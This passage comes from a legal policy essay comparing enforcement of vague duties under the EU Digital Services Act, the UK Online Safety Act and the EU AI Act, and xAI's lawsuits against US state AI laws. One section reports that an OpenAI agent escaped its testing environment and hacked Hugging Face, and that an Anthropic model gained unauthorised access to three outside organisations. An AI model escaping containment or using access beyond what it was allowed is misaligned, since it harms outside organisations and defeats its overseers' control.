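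Settlements may explain the pattern better. Under the DSA, a company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change its practices. In 2025 AliExpress made commitments on its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, among other things, and TikTok made commitments on its advertising archive on the day the Commission fined X. In November 2026 Meta promised simpler ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*). When a duty is specific, a company can see what the regulator wants and may find it cheaper to comply than to litigate. This may be why specific duties seldom lead to fines, with X as the exception.

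Three fines are too few to reveal the Commission's motives, and no court has yet ruled on any of them. The cases suggest that a regulator can enforce a vague duty by starting with the paperwork. The Commission can show that a risk assessment is poor by pointing to a gap in the document, without saying what level of risk would have been acceptable. Temu's fine covered only its risk assessment. In a separate preliminary finding in November 2026, the Commission accused Temu of also failing to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

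A company's own reports can also become evidence against it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission also suggested measures that might have been reasonable, such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta received these suggestions more than two and a half years after the investigation began.

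A frontier developer's published risk reports could be used in the same way. That would help a regulator with few experts of its own, but also give the developer's lawyers a reason to make the reports less candid.

### X's appeal

X's owner Elon Musk and several of his companies brought four separate cases against the €120 million fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026 (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine*). EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the case of X.AI Holdings, the holding company for X and the AI developer xAI. xAI has also sued over AI laws in American states.

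Two of X.AI Holdings' eight arguments concern the most specific duties in the case. The company says that the Commission read Articles 39 and 40(12) as setting requirements for the scope and form of the archive and the data access that are not in the text. It does not deny that it needs an archive, but it disputes how good the archive has to be. This argument is narrower than one about what "proportionate" means, and if X loses, other platforms will know fairly precisely what to build.

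X.AI Holdings' first three arguments concern who can be held responsible. The DSA imposes duties on the "provider" of a platform, and the Commission treated Musk and several of his companies as a single economic unit. X.AI Holdings argues that this approach has no basis in the DSA. The outcome could matter more than the €120 million fine, because a larger group has a larger turnover and therefore a higher maximum fine. As in DSG's dispute about "personal data", the company is contesting the meaning of a term that sounds straightforward.

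X.AI Holdings also says that the Commission should have considered the novelty of the infringement when it set the fine. The Commission did so for AliExpress, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). A discount for novelty is fair to a company that could not have known exactly what the law required, but it also lowers the financial risk of being the first to test a vague duty.

The lawsuits have not stopped X from making changes. On 16 July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA (Eunews, 2026). It accepted Temu's plan in October (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal.

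### Challenges to designation and to supervisory fees

Several companies sued much earlier, over whether the strictest duties applied to them. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells both its own stock and goods from other sellers, and only the part of its business that hosts other sellers is an "online platform" under the DSA. Zalando estimated that about 30 million people a month used that part, well below the threshold for the strictest duties, while the Commission counted all 83 million visitors. The General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). It held that because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' goods, the Commission could assume that all of them had.

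The General Court also rejected Zalando's argument that the designation rules were too uncertain to be lawful (Gazette.ie, *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*). Zalando has appealed, claiming that the court reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026).

Amazon argued that an online shop does not create the kinds of systemic risk that justify the extra duties. It lost in November 2025 and has also appealed. Earlier, in September 2023, the General Court's president had suspended Amazon's duty to publish an advertising archive, because the company could not make confidential information secret again after publishing it. The Court of Justice lifted the suspension six months later because a delay of several years could undermine the aims of the DSA. Without that second ruling, Amazon could have avoided publishing an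 archive for more than two years while pursuing a case that it lost. Later applications by pornography sites to suspend the same duty failed, as Peers reports.

The Commission's clearest defeat under the DSA came in September 2025, when the General Court annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees. Very large platforms pay a yearly fee for their own supervision, and the amount depends partly on how many users they have. Meta and TikTok challenged the method for counting those users. The Commission had laid down the method in individual decisions, but the DSA required it to use a delegated act, a form of general legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

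The companies gained little money from the ruling, because the court left the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct its mistake. But the Commission lost even though its fee calculation was precise, unlike a vague duty, because it had put the calculation in the wrong kind of legal instrument. A regulator that fills in the details of an AI law will need clear authority to do so and must follow the required procedure.

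### Ofcom's codes as a safe harbour

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take "proportionate measures" against illegal content. When deciding what is proportionate, the company and the regulator must consider the findings of the company's risk assessment and the company's size and capacity. This standard is about as vague as Article 35 of the DSA. Unlike the DSA, though, the Act requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to write codes of practice that serve as a safe harbour, so the law treats a platform that adopts the measures in a code as having complied with the corresponding duty.

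Ofcom's code on illegal content largely settles what platforms should do about strangers messaging teenagers. On services with a significant risk of grooming, children's accounts should by default receive direct messages only from people they are already connected with. A company that follows the code does not have to prove that this measure is proportionate, because Ofcom considered the costs and benefits before writing the code. A company can choose another solution, but it must record what it did and how that meets the duty. It then faces the same argument about proportionality as every EU platform.

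The Act requires the measures in Ofcom's codes to be proportionate, technically feasible and clear enough for companies to understand what they involve in practice. Ofcom consults the public and sends its draft to a minister, who can order changes in limited circumstances. Parliament then has 40 days to reject the code.

The Act became law in October 2023, but the duties on illegal content took effect only in March 2025, when the first codes were ready. Ofcom must also keep the codes up to date, and in November 2026 it set out stronger measures against child sexual abuse material (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). Until Ofcom revises a code, a platform that follows it has no legal incentive to deal with a problem the code misses, although the platform must still assess its risks. A safe harbour for frontier AI would have the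 same weakness, and new problems in that field may appear faster than a regulator can consult on them.

A company can appeal Ofcom's finding of breach or fine to the Upper Tribunal, which must apply judicial review principles. Ofcom and the CMA can both fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but companies can appeal only the CMA's fines on the merits.

### Wikipedia's lawsuit and the demands for data

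A charity brought the first major lawsuit under the Online Safety Act. The Act imposes heavier duties on "Category 1" services, which a minister defined in early 2025 using numerical thresholds. One test covers services with more than 34 million UK users and an algorithm that recommends content. Another covers services with more than seven million users if people can also forward or share content.

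The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, feared that tools its volunteers use to find new articles would count as recommending content. A Category 1 service must offer to verify its users' identities and let them filter out unverified users. The Foundation argued that a vandal could use the filter to stop anonymous volunteers from correcting false information on Wikipedia.

The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025. The judge found that the minister had acted rationally, and considered the human rights arguments premature because Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1. He also warned Ofcom and the government that the ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would seriously hinder Wikipedia. The figures of 34 million and seven million had been chosen with social media in mind. Like Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, they applied to a case that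 their author had hardly considered.

Ofcom had planned to publish its list of Category 1 services in the summer of 2025 but postponed it to 2026, partly because of the lawsuit. The postponement also delayed the heavier duties on every other large platform, so Meta and TikTok benefited without paying for the lawsuit.

In February 2026 Ofcom ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide detailed figures on how they moderate content and how many users had seen harmful material. X called this the most burdensome request it had ever received from any regulator and said that complying would cost millions of pounds (InternetUA, *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора*, 2026). The three companies went to court that year without waiting for a fine, much as American companies challenge state laws on child-safe design in advance.

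The companies lost on 30 October. Their main argument was that Ofcom was trying to get around the limits of the Act's separate system for publishing transparency reports, which covers less information and had not yet taken effect. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the judges replied that Ofcom wanted the data for its own work, not for publication. They found the companies' argument too weak to deserve a full hearing. The companies also failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

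Broad wording helped the regulator in this case because the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand "any information that they require" for its online safety work. That leaves a company few ways to argue that a request exceeds Ofcom's power. A legislature can therefore define a regulator's investigative powers broadly even if it wants to define companies' duties precisely.

Meta has also gone to court over how Ofcom counts revenue for fees and fines (Stanciuc, *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court*, 2026). According to InternetUA, Meta was still waiting for a ruling at the end of October and was separately contesting WhatsApp's classification. These lawsuits concern definitions, data and money rather than whether a platform's safety measures were proportionate, perhaps because the codes leave less to dispute about the duty itself. But Ofcom opened its first formal investigation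 of Meta under the Act only in October 2026, so large platforms have had little reason yet to argue about proportionality in court.

### Fines that nobody pays

Ofcom has so far fined mostly small services based abroad. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), Ofcom's director of online safety wrote that it had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers. Only two had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

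Many of the fines concern fairly clear failures. In September 2026, for example, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The Act's requirement that age checks be "highly effective" leaves some room for argument, but a site with no checks clearly fails it. The provider has since introduced age checks.

The American message board 4chan has refused to comply with the Act at all. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to provide information, and £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, arguing that it was violating their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, is immune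 from such lawsuits. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) quotes him as writing that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

The judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment, so the forums could still raise that question if Ofcom tries to collect its fines in the United States. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, argues that Ofcom has already given up. He quotes its chief executive telling MPs that foreign courts might leave it unable to recover the money. Byrne's claim overstates what she said, since Griffiths wrote two weeks earlier that Ofcom was pursuing every provider with an overdue fine. But Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site solely because the provider has not paid a fine.

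4chan could avoid paying without relying on a vague term because it has no staff or property in the UK. Griffiths points out that the largest technology companies usually have assets there, which makes it relatively simple to collect a fine from them. A frontier developer with offices and customers in London could not easily copy 4chan, so it would have to dispute what the law requires.

### When the duties get their meaning

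The EU and the UK started with similar words and gave them meaning at different times.

| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures | "Proportionate" measures |
| Who fills in the details first | Each platform, in its yearly risk assessment | Ofcom, in codes that Parliament can reject |
| Effect of following official guidance or a code | Helps the company's case but does not guarantee compliance | The law treats the company as compliant |
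| Who reviews a fine | The EU courts, which can also change the amount | The Upper Tribunal, on judicial review principles |

The Commission has published guidelines on elections and on protecting children, and platforms can sign voluntary codes of conduct, but a company that follows them can still be in breach. The EU AI Act's code of practice does not provide a full safe harbour either. The DSA's approach let the duties start sooner, since the first platforms had to comply four months after the Commission designated them in April 2023. But there was no final decision on what counts as an inadequate risk assessment until May 2026, when the Commission fined Temu.

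British platforms waited 17 months for their duties to begin, but they had Ofcom's code on the first day. Having the code by the time the duties begin is clearly better for a company that wants to comply. It also means that a platform that ignored the code and did nothing else would struggle to claim that it had misunderstood the law. But this approach requires Ofcom to know in advance which measures work. Ofcom could draw on years of experience with grooming and illegal images, while an AI regulator would have much less evidence about how to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

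## The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2024. The Act uses numerical thresholds to identify the companies with the heaviest duties, as the Digital Markets Act does, but it describes those duties mostly with standards, like the Digital Services Act. A voluntary code of practice supplies some of the missing detail. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, but the EU courts have not yet ruled on what those duties mean.

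### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Experts could dispute that comparison at length, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

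A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. In the notification, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might say that the model was inefficient to train and performs far worse than the leading ones. The Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". The DMA has a similar rebuttal process, so the judgment in ByteDance's appeal may indicate how strong such arguments have to be.

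Developers can also dispute which operations count toward the threshold of 10^25. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns during training. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. If another model of the same size generated eight trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that took another 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Including them brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

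The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count the operations used to generate such synthetic data toward the threshold of 10^25, and accept estimates accurate to within 30%. The guidelines do not bind judges, so a developer near the threshold could challenge this method. The leading developers would gain little by doing so, because their models far exceed the threshold, and would gain more by disputing the duties themselves.

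### What a developer could dispute in Article 55

*Article 55* of the AI Act, as published by RGPD, requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements can conflict, because methods keep improving while experts work to agree on a standard. Suppose a university publishes a better way to detect dangerous abilities in March, and a developer releases a model in May after testing it with the older method that most companies use. The AI Office could argue that the older method no longer reflects the state of the art, and the developer could reply that nobody has standardised the new one.

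The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is even vaguer. Under the definition quoted in *Article 55*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. If a model explains how to attack a water plant, its developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models because older, freely available ones give the same help. The Act also doesn't specify how far a developer must reduce a risk. A company that halves the chance of a disaster has mitigated the risk, even if the remaining chance is still far too high.

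Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", which raises the familiar question of when the reporting period starts. They can also dispute what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a model breaks into another company's network and copies some files, the incident may not meet any part of this definition.

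The last of the four duties listed in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) is to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Thieves who copy a model's parameters can run the model themselves and remove its safeguards. Article 55 does not specify which attackers a developer must be able to resist, and security that stops an ordinary criminal may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Unlike Article 32 of the GDPR, it also doesn't list factors to weigh, such as cost, so a court would have little text to guide its decision.

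### What the Code of Practice settles

In July 2025 the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. Its safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments. CSET, an American research centre, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Some of the commitments are close to rules, but others replace one vague word with another.

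| Duty in Article 55 | More precise commitments in the Code | What developers can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reflecting the "state of the art" | Use outside evaluators as well as the company's own, with limited exceptions | Whether the evaluators are "adequately qualified" and the methods are up to date |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" and the safety margin "appropriate" |
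| Reporting incidents "without undue delay" | Report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer became aware that its model was involved |
| "Adequate" cybersecurity | Keep a register of devices that store the parameters, and encrypt the parameters | Which attackers the security must stop, and whether other measures work as well |

The reporting deadlines are the clearest improvement on the Act. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline covers some breaches that may fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident.

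The Code is much less precise about acceptable risk. Each developer writes its own criteria, which usually describe measurable levels of capability, and promises to proceed only if the risks are acceptable under them. The AI Office can check whether the company followed its own criteria, much as the Commission has used platforms' own risk assessments against them. The Office would find it harder to prove that the criteria were too lenient, because the Code requires only that they be "appropriate".

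A draft from March 2025 had a more specific security standard, which referred to the third of five security levels defined by the American think tank RAND. That level is meant to stop well-resourced criminals and insiders. The final version lets each developer set its own security goal, as long as the goal covers attackers who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer should expect. This allows a developer to adapt its security to the model, but leaves room for disagreement about which attackers the developer should have expected.

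The Code does clarify "state of the art", which it describes as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A signatory therefore can't defend an outdated test merely by showing that every competitor uses it. It can still use a different method if it shows that the results are at least as good.

### Signing and refusing to sign

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

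Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The objection about scope has some basis, since Article 55 mentions neither outside evaluators nor a five-day deadline. The objection about uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that rejects the Code must rely on the Act's own words, such as "adequate" and "undue", which are even vaguer. But that vagueness also gives Meta more room to argue in court.

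The European Commission says developers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with the Act. This protection is weaker than Ofcom's safe harbour. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and under Article 55 only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

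Signing the Code still has practical advantages. Signatories benefit from increased trust, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Developers that do not sign have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that these developers compare their own measures with the Code and warns that they may receive more requests for information, so they may end up explaining every departure from the Code anyway.

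A signatory that violates the Code does not automatically breach the Act. If it reports a break-in after eight days, it has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act. The company could argue that eight days was not an "undue" delay in the circumstances. The Code would be strong evidence against it, since the company had agreed that five days was feasible.

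### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission usually starts by asking questions. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send a new one and then fine the company for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also evaluate the model, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to demand access to source code, parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model. A developer can dispute whether such access is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

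The Commission can then ask for changes under Article 93, but the article's wording gives developers grounds for a challenge. The Commission's general power to demand compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which set duties for all general-purpose models, but not to Article 55. To require better security, the Commission would probably have to use its separate power to demand mitigation measures. That power applies only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so a developer could challenge the evaluation as well as the demand. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

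Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, but supporting evidence does not count, so a developer that can afford expensive experts can submit thousands of pages of technical reports.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). The percentage is half the maximum under the DSA. A developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI's approximate rate in November 2026, could be fined at most $1.5 billion.

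Article 101 also requires the Commission to find that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer could argue that it made a careful but mistaken judgment about what "adequate" meant. This defence may not succeed. In a 2013 competition case involving the logistics company Schenker, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape a fine because its lawyers gave it wrong advice.

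The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so a developer that loses on whether its security was adequate could still persuade the judges to reduce the fine, as Intel did.

### Urgent measures and suspensions

The Commission can also act before the main dispute begins. Under its procedural regulation, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a provisional finding that the developer broke the law.

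A developer would have a plausible challenge to this power. The AI Act's chapter on supervising model developers does not expressly provide for interim measures, whereas the DMA and the DSA do. The Commission based its regulation on provisions that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and a company could argue that the power to stop a release is more than a procedural detail. The Commission lost the case over Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees because it used the wrong kind of legal instrument. Here, the Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly.

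A developer that asks the court to suspend the Commission's decision during a lawsuit would probably find irreparable harm the hardest requirement to meet. An order to hire more security staff would cost money, but EU judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable. A developer ordered to withdraw its main model could argue more convincingly that it would permanently lose its place in the market. An order to hand over parameters resembles Amazon's duty to publish its advertising archive, since neither company could make the information secret again. But the Commission would have to keep the parameters confidential, which weakens the comparison.

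### A dispute over "adequate" cybersecurity

Suppose a contractor copies the parameters of a developer's best model in late 2026 and passes them to a foreign intelligence service. In January 2027 the Commission asks the developer how it protected the parameters. The Commission learns that a single employee could approve copying them to another machine, and that no alarm went off when the contractor copied them.

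The developer has signed the Code and has a written security goal. It replies that the goal covered criminals and dishonest employees but not contractors recruited by a foreign state, and that two of its competitors used the same approval system. The Commission answers that a company with such a capable model should have expected interest from spies. Both positions are compatible with the Code. The theft alone would probably not settle the dispute, because the Court of Justice has held under the GDPR that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate.

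In January 2029 the Commission fines the developer €400 million. The developer challenges the fine in the General Court, arguing that the Commission applied a standard nobody had stated before the theft, relied on hindsight, and failed to prove negligence. The losing side then appeals to the Court of Justice on points of law, including what "adequate" means.

| Step | Time since the previous step | Date |
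|---|---|---|
| Request for information | | January 2027 |
| Fine | 24 months, as in the DSA case against X | January 2029 |
| Lawsuit | About 2 months, the usual deadline | March 2029 |
| General Court judgment | 31 months, as in Meta's challenge to its DMA designation | October 2031 |
| Court of Justice judgment | 34 months, as in Google Shopping | August 2034 |

On these figures, the dispute would last seven years and seven months, but it could easily take longer. The General Court took 50 months to decide Google Shopping, and if the Court of Justice sent the developer's case back, as it did Intel's, a second General Court judgment might not come until December 2038. An expedited procedure like the one ByteDance got could produce a first judgment within eight months of the lawsuit being filed, but a developer that wants delay would not ask for one.

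If the company lost in August 2034, paying the €400 million fine late would save it only about €36 million in 2029 terms, before legal costs and bank charges. This assumes that it provides a bank guarantee, earns 5% a year on the money and owes simple interest of 3.5%, the rate under the EU's usual formula when the central bank's rate is 2%. A favourable interpretation of "adequate" could be worth much more, because it would apply to every later model.

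The dispute is most dangerous for the public during the two years before the fine. Unless the Commission uses its interim powers, the developer can keep the same approval system while officials investigate, and somebody else could steal its next model. In its final judgment in 2034, the court would be assessing a security system from 2026, so the ruling would help later regulators only if it included a general principle, for example that developers of the most capable models must plan for attacks by states.

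### Enforcement since August 2026

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The rules now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 101 or postpone enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models. These developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

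The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how the companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. So "adequate" cybersecurity was among the first subjects the AI Office examined.

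Two incidents in the summer then led to a more urgent case. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

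The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed since (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). As of late November 2026, the Commission had announced no fine against either company. Its resources are small compared with the companies'. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though outside experts can help.

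The incidents have also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. Virkkunen thinks the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)).

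The Commission can reasonably answer the lawyers that Article 55 applies before release. The article tells developers to address risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, and the word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". However, the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well. The developers' argument is weaker if the model was already available to customers.

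A developer could refuse to answer the AI Office's questions by arguing that the Act does not apply to its tests. The Commission could then fine it for refusing. In the first judgment on these powers, the court might decide only where testing ends and leave the meaning of "adequate" and "state of the art" for a later case.

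## xAI's lawsuits against state AI laws

An American company can sue over a law before any regulator has contacted it, whereas in the EU a developer usually has to wait for a Commission decision before going to court. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over three AI laws. Colorado's law was very vague and Minnesota's was quite specific, so the cases show which arguments a developer still has when a legislature writes a precise duty.

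### Suing before anyone has been penalised

A pre-enforcement challenge contests a law before anyone has been penalised under it. States are generally immune from lawsuits in federal court, but since a 1908 Supreme Court ruling, companies have been able to sue the official who would enforce the law, usually the state's attorney general. The company has to show a credible threat that the official will enforce the law against it, but it doesn't have to break the law first and risk large penalties.

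Such a case can take years, so the company usually asks for a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement until the judge decides the case. To get one, the company needs a strong enough case and a threat of irreparable harm. A free speech claim helps show irreparable harm, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable. A company that objects only to the cost of complying has a harder time showing such harm.

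Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, judges can strike down a law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. In 1982 the Supreme Court said that judges should tolerate less vagueness in laws that threaten free speech than in laws that regulate business, because companies can take legal advice and ask the regulator to clarify the rules.

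"Reasonable care" has a long history in negligence law, so a company that challenges only that phrase as vague will probably lose. Wyndham's similar argument about data security failed in 2015. A vagueness challenge works better against a new phrase, especially one that affects what people may publish or see.

### NetChoice v. Bonta

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 contains several such phrases. It applies to online services that children are likely to use. Companies may not use a child's personal information in a way they know, or have reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or well-being. The Act applies the same test to some manipulative designs, known as dark patterns.

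Suppose a video app uses a 15-year-old's viewing history to recommend videos, and she stays up until 1 a.m. watching them. Losing sleep is bad for her, but the Act does not specify how much lost sleep is "material". The same recommendations might be harmless for a 17-year-old and upsetting for a 7-year-old. Negligence law has centuries of rulings on what a careful person does, but courts had rarely had to decide when a recommendation damages a child's well-being.

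NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued in December 2022, a year and a half before the Act was due to take effect. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole Act in September 2023 on free speech grounds. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld only part of her injunction, mainly the part blocking a requirement that services report on how they might expose children to harmful content. It told her to look at the other provisions more carefully. She blocked the whole Act again in March 2025.

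In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit narrowed the injunction a second time. It continued to block the restrictions on children's data and dark patterns, because wording such as "materially detrimental" was probably too vague. But it treated the Act's open terms separately and held that NetChoice had not justified blocking the entire Act.

All of these rulings were preliminary. When the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2026, the vague restrictions had still never applied, 20 months after they were due to. NetChoice had gained that delay without a final ruling that any part of the Act was unconstitutional.

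### Colorado's duty of "reasonable care"

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to "use reasonable care" to guard against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, education or healthcare, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains.

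Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of male applicants for interview and 22% of female applicants. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated such a gap as a warning sign, because the lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher one. Colorado's Act set no such threshold. It covered only "unlawful" differences, so the developer would have needed to know whether the gap broke some other law, whether it could have foreseen the gap, and how much testing a careful developer would have done.

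Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. A bill to rewrite it failed in 2025, and that August the legislature postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It argued that the Act was void for vagueness because it did not adequately define "reasonable care", "algorithmic discrimination" or "high-risk artificial intelligence system". According to Barnes & Thornburg, xAI said that this left developers without fair notice and gave the attorney general almost unlimited discretion. These are the two standard grounds of the vagueness doctrine.

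The complaint included three other constitutional claims. xAI said that the Act would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views on fairness, that a single state was in effect regulating the whole country, and that an exemption for systems that increase diversity was itself discriminatory.

The vagueness claim was plausible but not especially strong. The Act presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it followed the Act's more detailed duties, and the attorney general could write rules to clarify those duties. That gave companies far more guidance than the words "reasonable care" alone. xAI had a better point about the terms in combination, since a developer had to interpret three of them before it knew what to do. The legislature repealed the Act before any judge ruled on the claim.

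The federal government joined the lawsuit on 24 April but did not adopt the vagueness claim. In its complaint, the Justice Department (2026) argued only that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the Act pushed developers to discriminate on purpose in order to remove unintended statistical gaps, and it also objected to the diversity exemption.

Clearer drafting would not have answered the federal government's objection. If Colorado had replaced "reasonable care" with a rule that selection rates for men and women must stay within five percentage points of each other, developers would have had fair notice. But the rule would also have pressured them much more obviously to adjust results by sex, which is what the government objected to.

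### Whether the lawsuit caused the repeal

Colorado repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). That was five weeks after xAI sued, but the timing alone does not show that the lawsuit caused the repeal.

| Date | Event |
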